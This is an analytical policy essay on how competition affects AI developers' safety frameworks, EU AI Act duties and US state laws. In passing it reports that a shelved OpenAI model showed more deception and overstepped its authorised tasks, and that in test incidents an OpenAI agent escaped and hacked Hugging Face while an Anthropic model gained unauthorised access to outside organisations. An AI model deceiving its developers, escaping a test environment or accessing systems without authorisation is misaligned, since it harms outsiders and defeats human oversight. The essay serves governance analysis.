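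The other companies' provisions vary in strength. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures depended on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but its framework still allows weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft compares its models with existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon compares its own with publicly available research and tools, which might include other models.

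Meta's definition of its critical threshold takes other models into account. A model meets the threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If Meta and a rival released models equally useful to a terrorist, a terrorist who lacked one could use the other, so on a literal reading neither model would meet the threshold. Meta would then have no safeguard to lower and no change to announce. Williams and colleagues caution that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

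These provisions spread quickly. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had none, and Anthropic's had only a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic adopted a broader clause in October 2024, and the other five companies had followed by April 2025. The companies may have been copying each other or reacting to the same competitive pressure, but we can't tell which from the dates alone.

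### Does a second risky model add little harm?

The argument for competitor clauses has some force. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model, blocking the request may achieve little, and the developer could spend the money on a more effective safeguard. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable. They also suspect that companies worry about falling behind if they alone pay for strict safeguards, although no framework gives that as a reason.

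The argument works only if the terrorist knows about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt that the first two conditions always hold and think the third is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can be more useful in combination. A developer with a famous product should be particularly careful, since many people would try that product first.

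The argument mostly fails for accidents, because the risk to each company's users depends on that company's own safeguards. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million with a mental health safeguard and ten in a million without it. A small company with 10 million users drops the safeguard and harms 100 people, while a large one with 90 million users keeps it and harms 90. If the large company then drops the safeguard too, it harms 900. Total harm rises from 190 people to 1,000, even though the rival had already dropped the safeguard.

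The risk of losing control of a model also grows with the number of models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control and causing a disaster, two similar but independent models have a combined chance of about 2%, and five have a combined chance of almost 5%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make each other more dangerous, which could raise the combined risk further.

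Small increases in risk can also accumulate when companies take turns citing each other to justify weaker safeguards. If ten successive decisions each raise total risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%, although each company could say that its own contribution was not meaningful. OpenAI's promise to remain stricter than the rival should limit this. If two companies made the same promise and knew exactly how good each other's safeguards were, the stricter company could relax its safeguards towards the weaker company's level, but the weaker company could not respond by going lower.

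In practice, companies don't know exactly how strict their competitors' safeguards are. A company may keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't detect all of them by testing the finished model. Suppose company A blocks 96% of dangerous requests and company B blocks 95%, but each underestimates the other by four percentage points. B thinks A blocks 92% and lowers its own rate to 93%. A then thinks B blocks 89% and lowers its own rate to 90%. Each company believes it is still the stricter one, and each can use the other's cut to justify its next.

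OpenAI's other conditions might stop this exchange, because if a company published its comparison, the rival could correct it. But Williams and colleagues found no explanation in the frameworks of how companies would compare safeguards, and found that developers appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own. A court might also question a company's decision to remove a protection because a rival had none. Having recognised the danger and protected people against it, the company would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

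European transport regulation uses marginal risk differently, to set a minimum level of safety. One principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### How Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

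Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. A competitor clause allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy that removed the general commitment to pause.

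The new policy separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go further and show that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to defeat the safeguards. That would probably require security close to Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic does not commit to reaching that standard alone.

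Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

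These statements are the best evidence that competition has changed a safety framework. They are not conclusive, because a company may prefer to blame its rivals rather than admit that a promise had become too expensive or too difficult to keep. Separately, Anthropic found its old lists of required controls too rigid. It changed its promise because it feared that less careful rivals would overtake it if it paused, a situation it acknowledges "has not yet arisen".

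It is much less clear that competition reduced Anthropic's actual assurance work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguards, although GovAI's first reaction to the update was "rather negative". The new policy also requires Anthropic to report on its models' risks every three to six months. In terms of the earlier two-firm example, Anthropic did not cut its assurance in February, but it reduced the penalty for cutting it later.

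The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the policy change on the forum LessWrong, replies that its writer had always seen such policies mainly as a way to build consensus for regulation. A reader could fairly answer that the old policy was written as a commitment, whatever its supporters privately hoped it would lead to.

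The criticism returned in November, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement shows that withdrawing a promise can damage a company's reputation, but it adds no evidence about why Anthropic withdrew its promise.

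### What Anthropic promises about rivals now

Anthropic's old clause allowed it to do less if a rival was careless. Its new commitments mostly require it to do more if rivals are careful, or if it has no close rival. They cover three situations:

- Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
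- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their level of protection and delay its own work until it can.
- A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

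The second commitment resembles the mutual promise in the model by Han and colleagues, which takes effect only if everyone joins. It is fragile because a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. The first commitment applies only if Anthropic is well ahead, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Neither commitment to delay covers what may be the most likely case, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments do not cover, but it does not promise to.

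The policy also still allows Anthropic to consider marginal risk. If it thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, it can go ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small. It must then publish what it knows about rivals' capabilities and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. This procedure is stronger than a decision by the chief executive, but unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to stay stricter than the rival.

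### Changes to testing and safety teams

There is weaker evidence that competition has reduced testing itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Pressure to launch before rivals could explain this, but automation could too. OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on automated tests backed up by deeper reviews, and automated tests can finish in hours work that once took people weeks. An outsider would need to know which tests OpenAI had dropped and which it had only sped up to tell these explanations apart.

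In October 2024, Anthropic revised its safety framework to extend the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had made staff rush through frequent tests instead of doing more thorough ones and developing better methods. That explanation is plausible, and competition has not been shown to be the cause. In the same revision, Anthropic also dropped some numerical requirements for its tests, saying that specific methods soon go out of date.

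In a more serious report, the Financial Times said that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Because the two accounts conflict, the episode is poor evidence of competitive erosion.

### Delays and losses that developers accepted

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the nearly finished model in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model reportedly showed more deception and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

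OpenAI had already slowed some of its research that summer. Besides the two-week training pause described earlier, it stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It allowed this again in a limited form fairly quickly, but in mid-August a significant number of research projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

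In November Anthropic disclosed a delay of its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. The company will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic made these pauses voluntarily, within a year of dropping its commitment to pause.

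Moonshot gave up performance instead of time. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Removing the material suits a model that anyone can download, because users can remove a filter that blocks dangerous requests but cannot easily restore knowledge the model never learned.

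The safety benefit was probably modest, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the test fell only from 90.5% to 81%, and its predecessor had scored 33%. Other developers could use the model to justify weaker safeguards if they measure their own models against freely available ones, since anyone can now download a model that scores 81%.

### What made the costs bearable?

Some of these safety measures also made the product better. Companies and individuals increasingly let AI agents send emails, spend money and change code, and they don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI could therefore have lost customers by releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Competition discourages this kind of failure, much as Tsoy's model predicts for everyday errors, but it offers less protection against an AI system that serves its customers well and also helps a terrorist.

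The losses were also limited. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it went without a new version for only about a month longer than planned. Few of Moonshot's customers are likely to have chosen Kimi for its hacking ability, and in early December Kimi still ranked first among models that anyone can download in an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic lost more from its delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and a delay of that length would use up about half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival.

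After recent incidents, including the Hugging Face incident, another security failure could have brought OpenAI lawsuits or strict regulation. California law also barred OpenAI from ignoring its own published thresholds, although the company could have rewritten them.

Developers may also gain from being seen as careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real" but argues that the race to the top is a powerful way to counteract it. In the earlier example, a race to the top would raise T, the value of the trust a company loses by cutting its assurance.

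Amodei has an interest in this account because it also justifies Anthropic's decision to build frontier AI at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting tactic but worries that candidates may name a practice just to fit in, which would mislead other companies about its importance. He also points out that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race on capabilities as well as safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate".

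A recent example partly supports Amodei. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* a similar programme with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic's example, but the White House had also encouraged such steps across the industry. Both companies could therefore expect their rivals to face the same pressure, which makes a burdensome practice easier to adopt.

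OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot were at or near the front of their part of the market when they accepted these costs. A developer that had just lost its customers to a better model would find a six-week delay much harder to justify. Records of how companies made release decisions soon after a rival's launch would be a better test of voluntary restraint, especially if they included cases where safety staff had asked for more time.

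## Does the EU Code of Practice hold AI developers to the same obligations?

Developers that sell the most advanced AI models in the European Union have the same legal duties wherever they are based. The EU's Code of Practice, which they can sign to help show that they comply, adds a common procedure for assessing severe risks. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable and can release a model without waiting for anyone's approval.

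### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the binding law, and its Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a company that puts one on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the provider to document how it trained and tested the model, inform companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model openly under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

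Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses it if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. That threshold is a tenth of California's. Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, gives the providers of these models four more duties:

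- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- to record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- to protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The law also leaves many questions open, such as how long a developer should test a model and how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

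### Signing the Code or complying another way

The Code fills in some of this detail. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

Developers who sign the Code get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories have also set up a taskforce to apply the Code consistently. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, chairs the taskforce. But following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law, according to the safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

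A developer that does not sign the Code still has every duty in the Act. It has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", much as an aircraft manufacturer can use a different brake test if the authority accepts it. The Act expects a harmonised European standard to replace the Code, and developers that meet the standard will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

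The AI Office may already be judging all providers by the Code, including those that rejected it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that the Office's first formal requests treated providers as having either signed the Code or "complying with its three chapters another way" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Act requires less of companies that rejected the Code, since their means of compliance can be adequate without matching it chapter by chapter.

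### Who has signed

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories of the full Code. Many are smaller companies whose models probably fall below the systemic-risk threshold. The table shows the position of the developers that matter most for the safety chapter.

| Developer | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed all three chapters |
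| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter |
| Meta | Not signed |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Not signed |

xAI has made the same commitments on severe risks as OpenAI and Google. It has to show by means other than the Code that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

Chinese developers have the same legal duties as American ones if they offer their models in Europe. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) names DeepSeek among the companies the AI Office will monitor. Enforcement against Chinese developers is likely to be harder, though. The Commission can stop a company from offering a model in the EU, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded, and DeepSeek and Moonshot both release models for download. A developer with few European customers also has less to lose.

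### A new model under the safety chapter

If a signatory were about to release a model better at breaking into computer systems than any it had sold before, it would follow these steps under the safety chapter.

1. Framework. The developer writes a safety framework that defines tiers of risk, the safeguards for each tier and who is responsible. It must settle the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.
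2. Identification. The developer lists the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people.
3. Analysis. The developer tests the model, works out how each harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity. Testers have to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about.
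4. Decision. The developer compares the results with its tiers, adding a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.
5. Safeguards. If the risk is too high, the developer adds protections and assesses the model again. Its security also has to protect the model from theft, including by a group equivalent to ten professional hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.
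6. Report. By the release date, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risk is acceptable. If the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith, it can send a short version first and the rest up to 15 business days later.
7. Incidents. If the model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer has five days from learning of its involvement to report it. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

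Several of these steps make it harder for developers to narrow what their safety assurance covers. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in its framework in April 2025, but as a signatory of the Code it still has to assess manipulation. The Code also suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks and methods.

The sixth step is the main difference from aviation. The developer sends the report to the AI Office but doesn't need its approval, so it can start selling the model the same day. Unlike a firm that needs approval before it can sell, a developer that cuts its testing can earn money while the AI Office is still reading the report.

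### A common procedure with different limits

The Code makes the procedure much more uniform than the level of safety, as the table shows.

| | The same for every signatory | Left to each developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Four compulsory risks | Which further risks to include |
| Tests | State-of-the-art methods, with adequate time and access | Which tests to run |
| Acceptable risk | Written criteria and a safety margin | Where to set the limit and how large to make the margin |
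| Safeguards | Must withstand attempts to defeat them | Which safeguards to use |
| Incident reports | Deadlines and minimum contents | How much detail to give, in proportion to the harm |

The row on acceptable risk is the most important. Suppose one developer decides not to release any model that can break into a small company's network without human help, while another sets its limit at models that can break into a power grid. Both can follow the procedure, since each describes a measurable tier and justifies it. But the second developer can release a model that the first would have to hold back or restrict.

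The stricter developer then has a commercial reason to relax its limit. It can do so by updating its framework and recording what changed and why in a changelog that the AI Office will see. The AI Office could object, but the developer does not need permission first.

The measure on acceptable risk neither allows nor forbids a developer to take rivals' models into account, so these criteria could still include competitor clauses. For security, however, the Code explicitly permits a comparison with other models. A signatory can skip the security commitments for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. This exemption covers more models whenever a developer publishes a stronger one for download, even if that developer, like Moonshot, has not signed the Code.

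A competitor clause lets one careless developer lower the standard for others, but another provision could raise it over time. Signatories have to keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art" and review them at least once a year once the model is on the market. Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as research, governance and technology that go beyond best practice, which is what providers accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If Google developed a better test for cyber capabilities, the AI Office could therefore expect OpenAI and Anthropic to match it.

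It works better for methods than for limits. Researchers may agree that one test finds more of a model's dangerous abilities than another, but they cannot infer from that how many successful attacks society should tolerate. A lax limit might still count as a weakness in the framework, and the AI Office could try to challenge it on that ground.

The duty might also favour the richest companies. A developer with large computing resources could introduce an expensive test and argue that it is the state of the art, which would raise its rivals' costs. Two principles in the Code's introduction reduce this danger. A simpler method is enough if it can conclusively rule out the risk, and a cheaper method that gives equal or better results should count as an advance. These principles also make the Code less likely to entrench a bad standard.

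### Outside evaluation and its exemptions

In addition to its own testing, a signatory must bring in qualified outside evaluators who are financially and operationally independent of the developer. The evaluators need enough time, information and access to test the model properly, which can include access to a version with most of its safeguards removed. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, so full compliance would be a considerable change.

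One of the Code's two exemptions lets a developer proceed without outside evaluators if it searches early, for instance by keeping a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no qualified ones. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption is reasonable if evaluators are scarce, but the developer writes the call and could offer terms that few evaluators would accept.

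The other exemption is for a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares its new model with an earlier one, called the safe reference model, and has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from differences too small to matter.
- It knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

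The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer must also know the model thoroughly. The Code treats this second requirement as met for the developer's own models, but for other models only if the developer has all the information needed to assess them, including their parameters. A company therefore cannot use a rival's secret model as its reference.

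This gives established developers an advantage. Suppose an outside evaluation costs €3 million (an invented figure). A company that releases one leading model and five weaker versions might need to pay only once, an average of €500,000 per model. A newcomer with a single model would pay the full €3 million, even if its model were no more capable than the established company's weakest.

As with derivative aircraft, the difference has a safety reason, because the established company has evidence about a closely related product. The exemption also has a stricter limit than aviation's changed product rule, since a model clearly more capable than its reference no longer qualifies. But it relies on the developer's account of what has changed, as the FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS. A developer that uses the exemption must justify it in its Model Report, so the AI Office can at least question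 the comparison.

Models that were on the market before July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the full assessment, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. This gives a further advantage to companies that were selling models early, but probably not for long. AI has advanced so quickly that a model no better than those of mid-2025 would now struggle to win customers.

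### Lighter duties for small companies

The Code also makes some allowance for small and medium-sized companies and for slightly larger ones, which EU law calls small mid-caps. They can put less detail in their Model Reports if their size requires it, and they can make one board member, instead of a committee, mainly responsible for overseeing risk. They are not exempt from outside evaluation, but they can ask the AI Office for help arranging it.

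Most of this relief is from paperwork, a sensible way to reduce a fixed cost without reducing safety. A small company still has to assess the same four risks and show that its safeguards work. The eligibility rule is more doubtful. The EU usually defines a small or medium-sized company as one with fewer than 250 staff and either no more than €50 million in annual sales or no more than €43 million in assets. An independent laboratory with rich investors, few staff and almost no sales could therefore qualify for lighter duties, as it could under California's revenue threshold.

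### Meta's objections

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta had still not signed a year later.

Kaplan's second argument is partly right. Article 55 requires evaluation but does not mention outside evaluators, and the Act's introduction calls for outside testing only where appropriate. The Code makes outside testing the default. To address such concerns, the Code ties every commitment to an article of the Act and accepts other methods that work equally well. The Act already requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and the Code's drafters could reasonably conclude that a developer testing its own product falls short of that.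 Meta was also free to refuse, so any duty beyond the law applies only to companies that accepted it.

His argument about uncertainty is weaker, since a company that stays outside the Code knows even less about what the Commission will accept. The argument makes sense, though, if Meta feared that signing would give the AI Office more promises to hold it to.

Whether Meta gains a competitive advantage depends on what evidence the AI Office accepts from it. Suppose a signatory spends €4 million on outside evaluation (again an invented figure). If the AI Office accepted internal tests alone from Meta, Meta would save that €4 million. If the AI Office required equally strong evidence, Meta would save nothing and would also have to pay lawyers to argue that its approach was equivalent. The Act protects the confidentiality of the information developers submit, so competitors may never find out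 which treatment Meta received.

### Powers and penalties

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order providers to reduce risks, and restrict a model's sale in the EU. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

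A company with annual sales of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million, or 3% of sales. For a company with €100 million in sales, the maximum is €15 million, or 15% of sales. The Commission can impose a smaller fine in either case.

Losing access to the European market may deter a large developer more than a fine would. Suppose the developer could gain 5% of its annual sales by cutting its tests and releasing early, with a 50% chance of being caught. The penalty would have to exceed 10% of annual sales to deter it, so a fine of 3% would not be enough. If Europe provided a quarter of its sales, a six-month ban there would cost it another 12.5% of annual sales.

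The chance of being caught depends heavily on staffing. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. McNeil reported that the EU was adding 38 more employees, but those posts still depended on the 2027 budget. A regulation that took effect on 10 August lets the Commission appoint independent experts and sets out how providers must give access to their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Outside experts would help, but AI Office staff still have to decide which claims to test.

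An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), warns that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, a developer that reported its results honestly could attract more scrutiny than one that left out its worst results.

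Voluntary cooperation had already led to uneven scrutiny of developers. In May 2026 OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model, while a Commission spokesperson said the EU would secure access to Anthropic's Mythos, if needed, once the Commission's powers took effect in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The power to demand access removes the advantage a developer might gain by withholding it.

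### The first investigations

On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, asking some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that some providers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Asking companies different questions is not necessarily unfair, since an authority with few staff should concentrate on the largest risks.

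The most serious inquiries concern two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

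Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Does the law cover a model in testing?

Both incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act may not apply to tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A separate article of the Act also excludes such research from its scope, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot penalise the two companies for the incidents. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal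 commentary, calls the exclusion a structural loophole, because the law's duties depend on a model reaching the market and the dangerous events happened before that.

There are also good arguments against relying on the exclusion. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, a requirement that would mean little if the rules covered nothing before release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion would also be much harder to rely on if either company was using a model it had already released.

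The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that internal use can count as placing a model on the market when a provider builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. A developer that used an unreleased model every day to write its software might therefore be covered, while one that was only testing the same model might not.

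The Code appears to cover more than the Act, since signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. But the Code takes its definitions from the Act, so a company could argue that the Act's exclusion for pre-market research and development also applies to the Code. By signing, OpenAI and Anthropic may have accepted a broader responsibility than the Commission can enforce.

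Aviation doesn't have this gap, because a manufacturer needs special permission even to fly a prototype, which could crash on people who never agreed to the risk. An AI agent that escapes from a test can also harm outsiders, as happened with Hugging Face. The exclusion is the same for every developer, but it leaves out a stage of competition where speed may matter most. If developers use unreleased models to build better ones, a company that cuts internal assurance could gain a lead before any European duty clearly applies.

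### How uniform are the obligations?

The Code and the Act together go well beyond voluntary frameworks. Every signatory of the safety chapter must assess the same four hazards, and an authority can demand evidence from every provider in the European market. But a Model Report is closer to a declaration than to a certificate. The Code is therefore a fair test of whether a common procedure can slow the competitive erosion of safety assurance, but a poor test of whether a common level of safety can.

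The common procedure has barely been tested. By early December 2026, the Commission had had enforcement powers for only four months and had opened no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. The AI Office could learn a great deal by comparing how developers assessed the same risk, including how long they tested, whether outsiders took part and where they set their limits. The state-of-the-art duty would be working if limits became stricter after one developer improved its methods. If developers loosened their limits soon after a rival's release, competition would still be eroding safety assurance within the common procedure.

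The Code may also have influenced decisions that looked entirely voluntary. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September and Anthropic disclosed its training delay in November, soon after the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Both companies had committed under the Code to proceed with a model only if they found its risks acceptable. Neither publicly cited the Code as its reason, and each had other reasons, including the summer's incidents. Internal records from before and after 2 August would show whether the prospect of enforcement changed how they made these decisions.

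## Do other AI laws reach every competing developer?

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that apply in full to the largest American developers. A well-funded newcomer with few sales has much lighter duties, and a state would struggle to enforce its law against a company in China. Congress has not passed a frontier AI safety law, and opponents of strict rules often argue that the United States cannot risk slowing down while China is catching up.

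### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53 came first. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315.

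| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
| Every frontier developer publishes | A short report with each new model | Same | Same |
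| Large developers also publish | A safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, plus the results of audits |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
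| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |

Part of this uniformity came from weakening New York's law, which had been the strictest. The original act allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and lawmakers cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Illinois then went further than New York and California by requiring audits.

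All three laws require a large developer's framework to cover the same ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside testers. The developer decides where to set the thresholds and how strong the safeguards should be. The laws also penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so each extra promise adds legal risk, and its lawyers may advise it to promise little. The EU's Code of Practice counters this by requiring developers to keep their frameworks state-of-the-art, but the state laws have no equivalent. A developer that loosens its framework has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, so it could relax a safeguard the day after a rival's launch and explain why a month later.

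One shared definition works against competitor clauses. A developer can leave out of its assessment any risk from information that is already public, but only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model". It therefore can't discount a risk just because a rival's chatbot would give a terrorist the same help. But the definition doesn't stop a developer from writing a competitor clause into its framework.

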